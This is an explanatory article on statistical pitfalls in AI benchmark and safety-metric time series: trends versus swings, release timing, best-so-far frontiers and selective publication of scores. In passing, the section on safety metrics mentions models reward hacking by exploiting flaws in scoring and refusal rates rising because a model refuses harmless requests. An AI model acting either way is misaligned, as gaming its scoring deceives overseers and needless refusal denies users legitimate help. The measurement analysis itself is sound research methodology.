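# Separating real trends from cyclical artefacts in AI benchmark and safety metric series

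## What the series measure and why they swing

Researchers follow progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A developer or an outside tester scores a model on the tasks and plots the result at the model's release date. Scores for successive models form a time series, which people read much as economists read output or employment figures, to judge whether a recent rise will last and whether growth has sped up. Economists usually have decades of monthly or quarterly data, but a series of AI scores may hold only a few dozen points at uneven intervals, and the companies that build the models largely decide when a new point appears. Such a series can therefore show a rise, a fall or an acceleration that did not happen in the underlying systems, or hide a real one.

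### The measures

A benchmark score is usually the proportion of tasks a model solves. Near 0% and 100%, the score no longer distinguishes between models. For example, a weak model and a far weaker one both score about zero. Successive models pass quickly through the useful range in between, so a single benchmark rarely supports a long series.

A capability index joins many benchmarks to get round this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combined around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. They gave each model m a capability C(m), and each benchmark b a difficulty D(b) and a slope a(b), and chose the values that best reproduce the known scores under the rule

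score of m on b ≈ S( a(b) × [C(m) − D(b)] ),

where S is an S-shaped curve that runs from the guessing rate up to 100%. Two models that never took the same test become comparable if other models link their tests. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with one score per model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, computes its own version, the AECI, from internal as well as public benchmarks. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues themselves call over-simplified, and a developer who tunes a model for the included tests will raise its index without a matching gain elsewhere.

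A time horizon expresses ability in human working time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks, mostly in software and research, and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each. It then fits a curve with two parameters, which one can write as

P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [log h − log t])).

At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon has logarithm log h − 1.39/β, so it depends on the same two parameters and adds no independent information about the model. The horizon measures the human labour a model can replace, though readers often take it for the time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the same task much faster than a person. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

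Safety metrics are rates too, but of unwanted or protective behaviour, such as the share of answers with false statements or the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Another common metric is the rate of reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A change in such a rate needs more interpretation than a change in a test score. For example, a refusal rate can rise because a model refuses more dangerous requests or because it has started to refuse harmless ones. Some safety series have one value per released model, ordered by calendar date. Others have one value per checkpoint, a saved version of a model, ordered by the amount of training completed, and these can change a good deal before the model is released.

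Many published charts show only a frontier series, the best score so far. If y(t) is the newest score, the frontier is M(t) = max(M(t−1), y(t)). This series can never fall, so it doesn't show when new scores drop. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to represent how developers report scores in a simulated AI market.

### Trend, cycle, level shifts and noise

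Statisticians describe a series as a sum of parts:

observed value = trend + cycle + level shifts + noise.

For quantities that grow by multiplication, such as time horizons, the sum applies to the logarithm, which rises in a straight line when the doubling time is constant.

The trend is the lasting change in the measured quantity, excluding recurrent swings and noise. For models that advanced the state of the art, Ho and colleagues estimated an average gain of about 0.6 units a year on their scale, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

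A cycle is a recurrent swing of fixed or varying length. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) offers a possible example. Amin used the scores of 34 models to fit a line that predicts a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from its score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and then tracked how each laboratory's models deviated from that line. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13.1 points lower on GPQA Diamond than the line predicted, a swing towards coding, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.5 points higher. Amin counts three such swings at Anthropic. The evidence is thin because the line's 95% prediction interval is ±16.2 points, so even the deepest swing lies within the ordinary scatter of models. Sonnet and Opus are also separate product lines, so some of the difference may come from the type of model rather than its date.

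A level shift is a one-off jump after which the series grows at its old rate. Changing a test can easily cause one. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, converted eleven items to a forced-choice format in two revisions in September 2026 and warns readers not to compare scores across those revisions. The first version had 142 items, so if each counts equally, the conversions could move an unchanged model's score by up to 7.7 points.

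The remaining variation is noise, which can be very large. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is 11.2 times the lower, or 3.5 doublings. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every six to seven months, that interval spans 21 to 24 months of progress. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

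The equation has four unknown parts for every observed value, so the data alone cannot determine the size of each part. A rise of 0.3 units over six months might be ordinary trend, a level shift on a flat stretch, or the upward half of a swing. An analyst has to add assumptions, for instance that the trend is a straight line or that a level shift can occur only on a known date, and different assumptions can give different estimates from the same data.

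### The training cycle

The most likely source of recurrent swings is the way developers build models. A training cycle is the round of pretraining, post-training, testing and release that produces a generation of models.

In pretraining, a developer trains a network to predict text across a very large dataset. More computation and better data tend to raise many scores together, while a new mix of data can favour one skill over another. Over four releases, models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek moved from 11.2 points on the reasoning side of the line to 4.7 points on the coding side, which Amin interprets as an effect of this kind. But Amin worked from public scores without training records and attributed the shift to pretraining because it lasted, so the case cannot also be evidence that pretraining changes last.

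In post-training, the developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens behaviour that earns a high grade. Scores on the rewarded skills can rise sharply, while other skills can slip. Rates of refusal, flattery or reward hacking also rise or fall depending on what the graders reward.

A score can change while the model stays the same, because the tester chooses the prompts, the tools, the time limit and the amount of computation per answer. When Amin compared GPT-5.4 at its standard and highest computation settings, the model moved 7.8 points towards reasoning with the same weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). *Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for models that must answer without written-out reasoning. It reran some tests in a stricter output format when more than 5% of answers broke that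 rule, and its main results use whichever technique worked best for each model and test. Running each model only once would have produced lower scores in some cases.

At release, the developer picks a version, adds safeguards and sets a date. Picking the best of several candidates pushes the published score up, and added safeguards can push it down on tasks that resemble misuse. The release date is a weak guide to when the ability arose. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026, so a chart of public releases left out months of its recent work. Developers also pause training, which lengthens one release cycle without changing the next. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*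 reports that OpenAI paused deployment-focused RL training for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned RL run on hold, after a security breach and a warning about the hacking abilities of a coming model.

### How often laboratories advance

Dave and colleagues measured the rhythm of these rounds from Epoch AI's archive of scores. For each laboratory and benchmark they listed the dates at which the laboratory beat its own previous best, and took the mean gap between those dates. A release that set no record for its maker does not count, so the figures describe advances and not releases as such. For the five laboratories that had at some point held the overall lead since 2023, they report:

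| Laboratory | Median gap (months) | Mean gap (months) | Standard deviation (months) | Advances counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.57 | 4.39 | 4.92 | 127 |
| Anthropic | 2.88 | 3.08 | 1.14 | 117 |
| xAI | 3.03 | 2.94 | 0.59 | 23 |
| Google | 3.58 | 3.86 | 1.43 | 74 |
| Meta | 4.75 | 5.21 | 3.30 | 47 |

Meta's median is long partly because Meta appears on only nine of the twenty benchmarks. Medians by field, from reasoning to composite indices, range from 2.47 to 3.28 months. Dave and colleagues left out four benchmarks with very frequent or continuous updates, such as ARC-AGI-1, and cut off three others once leading models had exhausted them. These choices are sensible for setting a three-month reporting delay in their simulation, but they narrow the range of gaps that can appear.

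An average gap of three months is easy to mistake for a three-month period. If a laboratory advances at dates t(1), …, t(n), the gaps add up to the whole span, and the mean gap is simply

(t(n) − t(1)) / (n − 1).

The mean gap between advances depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of advances. Advances at months 0, 3, 6 and 9 have a mean gap of three months, and so do advances at months 0, 1, 2 and 9. The standard deviation is more informative. OpenAI's exceeds its mean, which suggests some very long waits among many short ones. Anthropic's recent releases look more regular. The models tested for *Think Fast* include versions of Claude Opus from May, August and November 2025 and from February and April 2026. But these are only five dates, and regular releases would not by themselves make scores rise and fall in step with them.

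This evidence does not establish a regular period in AI metrics. "Cycle" therefore mostly means an irregular recurrent swing, and methods that assume a fixed season, such as the adjustment that statistical offices apply to monthly retail sales, have no established period to rely on. The figures provide even less evidence about safety metrics, because the only benchmark that Dave and colleagues classify as safety is Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that measures a capability.

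### Company rules that depend on a rate

Some companies have tied safety duties to the speed of AI progress, so whether a change in speed is a lasting trend or a temporary swing has practical consequences for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) sets a threshold for automated research and development. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration". To meet the test for acceleration, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities, compared both with the rate it would expect and with the fastest extended rate it has observed without significant AI contributions to the research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for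 a substantial part of the doubling, so that a continuation of the trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

One footnote defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as the baseline would in two. If the baseline multiplies effective computing power by 9 each year, the doubled rate multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81, so the comparison is on a logarithmic scale. Another footnote requires the baseline's "extended" progress to cover at least three model generations but doesn't define a generation. Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 came out within six months of each other, so if point releases count, the baseline can cover a very short period.

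Anthropic had tightened this language earlier in the year. When it issued version 3.1 in April, it acknowledged that readers of version 3.0, from February, could take a doubled rate of progress to mean doubled researcher productivity. The current text excludes that reading. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its internal AI development, systematic alignment assessments, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. The words "or expect" also matter, because Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026 based on expected future models and its overall pace, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

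Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. Most such thresholds concern what a model can do, but the Critical level for self-improvement also considers the pace of progress. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical essay, summarises this test as a fivefold acceleration of generational progress, sustained for several months. The essay objects that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor the number of months. If the period were seven months, 35 months' worth of progress at the old pace would occur before the test was met. By 18 August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting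 the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so the fivefold test may not last.

A level shift could satisfy a doubling test even if the underlying slope never changes. Suppose capability grows steadily at 0.6 units a year, and a single improvement adds 0.3 units in the middle of a six-month window. Capability then rises by 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 units in half a year, or 1.2 units a year, which is exactly twice the baseline rate. Over two years that include the same jump, the average is (1.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.75 units a year, or 1.25 times the baseline.

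The critical essay instead proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon, as evaluated by an independent body, passes two months. A fixed limit would remove the need to estimate a slope, but the evaluator would still have to decide what to do when the interval around a single model's estimate runs from well below the limit to well above it.

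## How part of a slow cycle passes for a trend

A record that covers only part of a slow swing can look like a steady rise or fall. A pure sine wave shows how large the error can be, because it has no trend and the error can be calculated exactly. The sine wave is a simplified model, since swings in AI metrics have no established period.

### A straight line fitted to a sine wave

Suppose that a quantity varies around its average level as

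y(t) = A × sin(2πt/P + φ).

A is the amplitude, the greatest distance from the average, and P is the period, the time one full cycle takes. An analyst observes the quantity evenly over a window of length L and sets t = 0 at the middle of the window. The phase φ then gives the quantity's position in its cycle at t = 0. If φ = 0, for example, the quantity is rising through its average at the middle of the window.

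The analyst fits a line by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the data. For an evenly observed window, the slope is 12/L³ times the integral of t × y(t) from −L/2 to L/2. Multiplying the slope by L gives the fitted change, the amount by which the line rises or falls across the window. With θ = πL/P, integration by parts gives

fitted change = 6A × cos φ × (sin θ − θ cos θ) / θ².

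If the window runs exactly from a trough to the next peak, θ = π/2 and φ = 0, and the fitted change is 24A/π², or about 2.43A. The wave rises by only 2A. The line exaggerates the rise because the wave is steepest in the middle and levels off at both ends, while the line's slope is constant.

The fit also looks excellent. Its R², the share of the data's variance that the line accounts for, follows from two facts: a line that changes by D across the window has variance D²/12, and the half cycle has variance A²/2. Hence

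R² = [(24A/π²)² / 12] / (A²/2) = 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.99.

Over n whole cycles, θ = nπ and sin θ = 0. The largest possible fitted change is then 6A/(πn), with an R² of 6/(π²n²).

| Cycles in the record | Largest fitted change | R² at that phase | Fitted change per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.43A | 0.99 | 4.86A |
| 1 | 1.91A | 0.61 | 1.91A |
| 2 | 0.95A | 0.15 | 0.48A |
| 3 | 0.64A | 0.07 | 0.21A |
| 5 | 0.38A | 0.02 | 0.08A |

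A single complete cycle can thus produce a substantial slope, even though the record starts and ends at the same value, when the trough falls in the first half of the window and the peak in the second. If the record instead starts and ends at a peak or a trough, the fitted change is zero. The fitted change is proportional to cos φ, which exceeds 0.71 in absolute value for half of all phases. If the start date is unrelated to the cycle, there is therefore an even chance that the fitted change is at least 71% of the worst case.

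Under the formula, the fitted change never exceeds 2.62A, which it reaches when the window covers about two thirds of a cycle. An analyst with good evidence about the amplitude can therefore tell when a change is too large for the swing alone to explain. The swing adds nothing to the fitted change at certain window lengths, the shortest being 1.43 periods, whatever its phase, but choosing such a window requires knowing the period.

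### A failure rate measured on its way down

A failure rate on a safety test might swing 5 points either side of 20% in an 18-month cycle. A researcher happens to start measuring at the peak and stops nine months later at the trough. The rate falls by 10 points, from 25% to 15%, but a straight line fitted to the data falls by 24 × 5/π² = 12.2 points, from 26.1% to 13.9%. Both ends of the line lie outside the failure rate's actual range. Extending the line for another nine months gives a failure rate below 2%, when the true rate is back at 25%.

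Taking fewer readings changes the result little. Ten monthly readings without measurement error give a fitted fall of 11.5 points, and four quarterly readings give 10.5 points, both with an R² of 0.98. Even with only four readings, the standard test for a slope gives a p-value of 0.01, meaning that a slope at least this strong would appear 1% of the time if there were no trend and the readings varied independently. But each reading lies on the same smooth curve as its neighbours, so a valid test has to allow for the correlation between them.

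Even a small swing can distort a growth rate. At Ho and colleagues' average of 0.6 units a year, capability rises by 0.3 units in six months. A one-year swing with an amplitude of 0.12 units would add another 0.3 units to the fitted rise during its upward half, doubling the apparent rate. In the next six months it would cancel the trend, and progress would seem to have stopped.

### Series that wander without a period

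Many series drift up and down with no fixed period. The simplest model for them is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous value plus an independent random step. The effect of a step never fades, so a few steps in the same direction shift all later values. AI scores may behave partly like this, since developers reuse data, code and training methods from one model to the next. Even a percentage score, which must stay between 0 and 100, can drift far over a few model generations.

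The British statistician Udny Yule (1926) examined short stretches of two sine waves with the same period, a quarter of a period apart. Over a whole cycle, the waves have a correlation of zero. Over the quarter cycle in which one rises from its average while the other falls from its peak, the correlation is −0.92, and over the next quarter cycle, when both fall, it is +0.92. Yule described "quite high correlations to which we cannot attach any physical significance whatever" (quoted in Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*).

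Independent random walks can also be strongly correlated by chance. Ernst and colleagues proved that the correlation between two such walks has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. In their simulation with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. For two series of 10,000 independent observations, the range would be about −0.02 to 0.02.

Switching to ranks, which keep only the order of the values, helps only a little. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, derived long-run standard deviations of 0.47 for Spearman's rank correlation and 0.33 for Kendall's. The two coefficients use different scales, so the smaller number does not make Kendall's test safe. With 2,000 observations, a Spearman correlation beyond ±0.044 or a Kendall correlation beyond ±0.029 is significant under the conventional 5% tests. As the series gets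 longer, these thresholds shrink towards zero while the correlations stay as widely spread as before, so the probability of a false finding tends to one.

A longer record does not help, because a random walk's swings grow with the length of the record. Over four times the period they are typically twice as large, and with both axes rescaled the long record looks statistically the same as the short one. Xie and Zhu point out that shuffling the observations to obtain a reference distribution also fails, because it destroys the persistence that caused the problem. If a coding score rises and a refusal rate falls over ten successive models, the correlation between them is therefore weak evidence of a connection.

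*Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) studies AR(1) processes, which return to a fixed level because each value keeps only a fixed fraction of the previous deviation and adds a random step. The correlation between two independent series of this kind settles around zero as the record lengthens. But an analyst can hardly distinguish such a series from a random walk over a period much shorter than the series needs to return to its level.

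Fitting a trend puts time in place of the second series. For long random walks of n steps, each with standard deviation σ, the fitted change averages zero across many walks and has a standard deviation of about 1.10 × σ√n. The actual change from start to end has a standard deviation of σ√n, so a fitted line tends to overstate movement here too, though by less than it does for half a sine wave. Suppose the failure rate above has no trend and changes each month by a normally distributed random step with a standard deviation of 3 points. Across ten monthly readings, a fitted rise or fall of 11.5 points or more would occur about 22% of the time.

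Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, report that regressing a trendless random walk on time gives an R² of around 0.44, however long the sample. The ordinary 5% test for a trend requires an R² of only 0.16 with 24 observations and 0.04 with 100. Nelson and Kang found that conventional tests are strongly biased towards finding a trend, and that the Cochrane–Orcutt correction, which adjusts for the correlation between neighbouring errors, removes only part of the bias.

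More elaborate standard tests do not settle the matter either. Durlauf and Phillips (1986), in *Trends Versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, worked out mathematically what happens when an analyst fits a time trend to a series that lacks one. They concluded that standard F tests, which compare how well models fit, discriminate poorly between a trend and a random walk. They found the Durbin–Watson statistic more useful:

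DW = sum of (e(t) − e(t−1))² / sum of e(t)²,

where e(t) is the distance of observation t from the fitted line. The statistic is near 2 when these distances are independent and near 0 when they change slowly. For one random walk regressed on another, it tends to zero as the sample grows while the usual measure of significance grows without limit, as Phillips showed in *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*. In the example with ten monthly readings, DW is 0.96, a useful warning beside an R² of 0.98. A low value shows that the ordinary test is unreliable, though it leaves open whether the slope is real.

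### How many cycles establish a period

An analyst who suspects a cycle may look for repetitions, but a series that drifts randomly can also repeat by chance. Astronomers have met this problem with quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies, powered by black holes. A regular cycle in a quasar's brightness could mean that two black holes are orbiting each other. A search of 243,486 quasars found a candidate, PG 1302-102, with an apparent period of 5.2 years in about ten years of data.

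Vaughan, Uttley and colleagues (2016), in *False periodicities in quasar time-domain surveys*, re-examined 290 readings of this quasar taken over eight years. A sine wave fitted the readings far better than a constant level. They also compared the sine wave with a damped random walk, which wanders but tends to return to its average. The damped random walk predicted the data better, with a Bayes factor (a measure of how much better one model predicts the data than another) of more than 10⁶⁰. The sine wave could not account for details such as the different heights of the two peaks. The comparison shows that a damped random walk describes the quasar much better than a sine wave does, but it doesn't prove that a damped random walk describes it well.

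To see how often pure noise looks periodic, Vaughan and colleagues simulated 100,000 records from each of two wandering processes, using the dates of the real observations. About one or two in every thousand passed their test for a sine wave, so a search of 243,486 similar records would turn up roughly 240 to 490 false candidates. The original search listed 111, but the two numbers can't be compared directly because the selection rules differed and the simulations assumed better data than most quasars have. Most of the false cycles in the simulations repeated only 1.5 to 2.5 times within the record.

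The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the assumed noise. A process with stronger slow swings produced about one false cycle in 200 simulations, whereas overstating the measurement error reduced the number of false cycles more than tenfold. A significance test that assumes independent noise cannot replace these simulations, because rejecting that assumption shows only that neighbouring values are related. *Modeling the Time Variability of SDSS Stripe 82 Quasars* (2010) makes the same point about its best candidates for long periods, which each show a single apparent oscillation, as a damped random walk would be expected to produce.

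In a preliminary test, Vaughan and colleagues found that even true sine waves were hard to tell from noise when the record held fewer than two cycles, but fairly easy with about five. Five is a rough guide, and probably optimistic for AI, where series are short and swings irregular. By that guide, telling a yearly swing from noise would take about five years of comparable scores. The three swings that Amin counted at Anthropic would not establish a period even if each were clearly larger than the noise. Searching many laboratories and benchmarks for the most regular pattern makes chance findings even more likely.

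An analyst also needs more than two readings per cycle, or a fast swing can appear as a slow one. If a quantity swings every 3.5 months and a laboratory reports it every 3 months, the reported values appear to cycle every 21 months.

### Real trends mistaken for cycles

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real trend as part of a cycle. The half-cycle calculation also applies when the failure rate falls along a straight line, and half a sine wave with a suitable amplitude then accounts for 99% of the variance. In the earlier example, the typical gap between the curve and the line is 0.4 points. If each reading comes from 500 test cases, the sampling error at a failure rate of 20% is about 1.8 points, more than four times the gap. A good fit to a cycle is therefore no reason to reject a trend.

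An analyst who knows the period can fit a line and a sine wave together, but over a short record this makes the slope much less certain. With independent noise, adding the sine wave multiplies the slope's standard error by 1/√(1 − R²), where R² is the figure in the table above. The factor is 8.3 for half a cycle, 1.6 for one cycle and 1.09 for two. A slope over half a cycle that is no longer significant after the sine wave is added may still be real, because the record contains too little information to separate a trend from the cycle.

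Failing to rule out a random walk is similarly weak evidence against a trend. Suppose a series gains μ per step on average, with random variation of standard deviation σ. After n steps, the standard error of the average gain is σ/√n, so the average gain reaches twice its standard error only when n reaches 4(σ/μ)². If σ is three times μ, this takes 36 steps. Testing more often over the same period does not help, because it only divides the same movement into smaller steps.

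An analyst with data from less than one cycle can estimate how much a quantity changed, within measurement error, but cannot tell from the data alone whether the change will last. Theory may not answer that question either. Phillips notes in *Challenges of Trending Time Series Econometrics* that even economists get little guidance from theory about where trends come from. For AI metrics, records of what a developer changed in training can help if the analyst can identify from them a cause that would persist or reverse.

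Further readings can separate the explanations fairly quickly if the analyst writes down what each one predicts in advance. In the failure-rate example, the fitted line predicts 7.8% four and a half months after the record ends, while the 18-month cycle predicts 20%. A failure rate that stayed near 15% would match neither and would point to a one-off improvement.

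## How uneven release dates and best-so-far scores distort a series

The failure rate in the last section seemed to improve because the record covered only half a cycle, even though the readings came every month. AI developers release models at irregular intervals, and many charts show only the best score so far. Either practice can create a slope or change a real one while the underlying rate of progress stays the same.

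### Release dates and the fitted line

Suppose a failure rate swings 5 points either side of 20% once a year and has no trend:

y(t) = 20 + 5 × sin(2πt/12),

with t in months. A developer releases models in months 3, 7, 9, 20 and 21, and tests without measurement error give failure rates of 25%, 17.5%, 15%, 15.7% and 15%. A least-squares line through these values falls by 4.5 points a year. Monthly readings from month 3 to month 21 would give a fall of only 1.7 points a year, so the release dates account for most of the apparent improvement.

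The slope of the line is

slope = Σ (t(i) − t̄) × y(i) / Σ (t(i) − t̄)²,

where t̄ is the mean release date, here month 12. The further a release lies from the mean date, the more it can tilt the line, a property that statisticians call leverage. One extra point of failure in month 3 makes the fitted fall 0.42 points a year steeper, while an extra point in month 9 adds only 0.14. Without the first model, the line falls by just 1.1 points a year.

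The last two models also strongly affect the line, because both came out near a trough. If the developer had released them six months later, their failure rates would have been 24.3% and 25%, and the line would rise by 2.4 points a year.

Clusters of releases also make the evidence look stronger than it is. With the original five models, the standard test for a slope gives a p-value of 0.18, which few analysts would call significant. If the developer also releases three minor variants in month 21, each with a failure rate of 15%, the p-value drops to 0.03, although the variants add no information about how the failure rate changes over time. An analyst can average models released close together, but has to decide what counts as close.

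Real release dates are just as uneven. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, OpenAI's o1 held the record for 104 days before Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it by 2.0 points. OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini by 2.4 points only 16 days later. The first gain works out to 7 points a year and the second to 55, while Epoch AI puts the average since September 2024 at 14. Few analysts would calculate a rate from two models, but a window of a few months may contain only two or three records.

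Regular releases can mislead too, because a fast swing read too rarely appears as a slow one, which statisticians call aliasing. If a swing repeats every P months and readings come every d months, the apparent frequency is

|1/P − k/d|,

where k is the whole number that makes the result smallest. A yearly swing read every 11 months has an apparent frequency of 1/11 − 1/12 = 1/132, so it seems to take 11 years. Starting from the peak in month 3, seven successive models would have failure rates of 25%, 24.3%, 22.5%, 20%, 17.5%, 15.7% and 15%. This looks like five and a half years of steady improvement. Irregular dates rarely produce such a tidy false cycle, because no fixed interval keeps step with the swing, but they leave the slope at the mercy of individual dates.

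### The best score so far

The frontier series is a running maximum, so it leaves out OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which scored 149.6 on the ECI in November 2025, below the 150.0 that GPT-5 scored in August. That difference is well within the measurement error. The equivalent series for a failure rate records the lowest rate so far, and it can hide a much larger change. In the example with delayed releases, it would stay at 15% while the actual failure rate returned to 25%.

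The frontier also keeps lucky scores. If a model whose true ability is 70% happens to score 73%, that score stands until another model beats it. Later models with true abilities of 71% and 72% may not raise the frontier. The frontier then shows a jump, a stall and a second jump, although ability rose steadily.

Luck also makes the frontier rise with the number of attempts. The table gives the expected best of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last column applies this to models that all have a true ability of 70% on a 500-task test, where chance gives each score a standard deviation of 2.05 percentage points.

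| Models tested | Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 72.4% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.2% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 73.8% |
| 40 | 2.16 | 74.4% |

The nth of several equally good models has a 1/n chance of beating all the earlier ones, so 40 such models set an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/40 = 4.3 records. Testing one model repeatedly has the same effect. In Dave and colleagues' simulated AI market, each of the 40 rounds adds a new noisy measurement, and the published score is the best so far. On any benchmark present from the start, a developer whose models never improved would on average finish with a published score 2.16 standard deviations of the measurement noise above its true score.

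A faster release cadence can look like faster progress. Suppose developers release 10 models in the first year, and the models they release in the second year are no better on average. If they release another 10 in the second year, the expected best score so far rises by 0.33 standard deviations. If they release 30, it rises by 0.62, almost twice as much.

This effect is much smaller when models improve quickly. Suppose ability rises by 14 points a year and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, roughly what recent ECI intervals imply. On release dates, the frontier then averages about 0.04 points above the true level if models come out quarterly, and about 0.5 points above it if they come out monthly. Moving from quarterly to monthly releases therefore raises the frontier by about 0.4 points, or eleven days of progress. This doesn't change the long-run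 slope, but it could distort a slope estimated over a few months.

The table also overstates the effect of luck when models take the same test, because they tend to fail the same tasks. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the luck in real leaderboards while allowing for such correlations. They repeatedly drew small random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranked the models on each sample. They then measured how far each winner's sample score exceeded its score on the full benchmark, and scaled the excess down to match the full benchmark's larger number of tasks. To check the method, they ranked models on half the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction cut the average error for first place from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

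Xu and colleagues estimated that luck added 0.9 points to the two leading models' score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were less than 0.9 points. But luck probably inflated the earlier records too, so much of the inflation cancels when one record is subtracted from the next. The finding casts doubt on individual records more than on the year's total gain.

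ECI records are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for eleven of the records set after o1-mini in September 2024. Seven of these intervals extend below the previous record, three of them by less than 0.2 points. Luck matters most when models have similar scores. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which the bias from selecting the maximum builds up while candidates compete closely and becomes negligible once one has a clear lead.

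The number of records is also a poor measure of progress because successive improvements tend to shrink. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) collected 1,552 improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks up to November 2021. They converted error rates to log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. By their main estimate, the tenth improvement on a benchmark is typically about a quarter the size of the first. Most of the benchmarks had too few records to show whether a power law or an exponential decline fits better, but improvements shrink in either case.

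### Epoch AI's four versions of the data

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI prepared the data for each of its capability metrics in four ways to check whether its conclusions depended on how the data was prepared.

"State of the art on release" keeps only models that scored strictly higher than all earlier ones, each at its release date. It removes small and cheap models, which reveal little about the limits of the technology. But it has all the faults of a running maximum, and a line fitted to it weights every record equally, however close together they are. GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a median lead of about seven weeks. So GPT-4's long lead contributes one point to the fit, while the year to 9 June 2026 contributes nine.

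"Named releases" keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. This series can fall, and a developer cannot raise it by releasing many minor variants. But it depends on how companies name their products and on the analyst's view of what counts as minor. It also excludes every other developer, even one that sets a record.

"Daily maximum" repeats each record model's score on every day until the next record. Each day then counts equally, which stops a burst of releases from dominating the fit. However, it also repeats any error in a score. GPT-4's ECI score has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and the daily series would contain that score 352 times. The series also stays flat on most days and jumps on a few.

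"Daily interpolated" replaces the steps with straight lines between records. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 on 18 November 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 on 11 December, so the interpolated series rises by 0.09 points a day for the 23 days between them. Epoch AI uses this version because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. Interpolation corrects for the extra weight of clustered releases, but not for the lucky scores that come with more attempts, because it starts from the same records.

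Interpolation also uses information from the future. The value for 1 December, 154.2, depends on a score nobody could have known until ten days later. An analyst who tests forecasts on such a series has to redo the interpolation at each cut-off date, or the data before the cut-off will already contain information about the scores being forecast.

Interpolating scores between release dates adds no new observations. From March 2023 to June 2026, 18 models held the ECI record over nearly 1,200 days, so the effective sample size is at most 18. A standard formula that treated every day as independent would make the uncertainty of a fitted slope about eight times too small, since √(1,200/18) ≈ 8.

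Epoch AI avoids this error by comparing how well different curves predict later data. To check how stable the curves' ranking is, it drops single models from the release series and continuous blocks covering 10% of the data from the daily series. For the two release series, it also calculates forecast errors both per release and per day, so that periods with many releases do not decide the result. Its main conclusions held in all four versions, but three of the four use the same record-setting models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent datasets would be.

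### What developers choose to publish

None of these preparations can correct for tests that outsiders never see. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Developers could privately test several unreleased variants there and publish a score only for the one they released. The paper identified 27 private models that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period.

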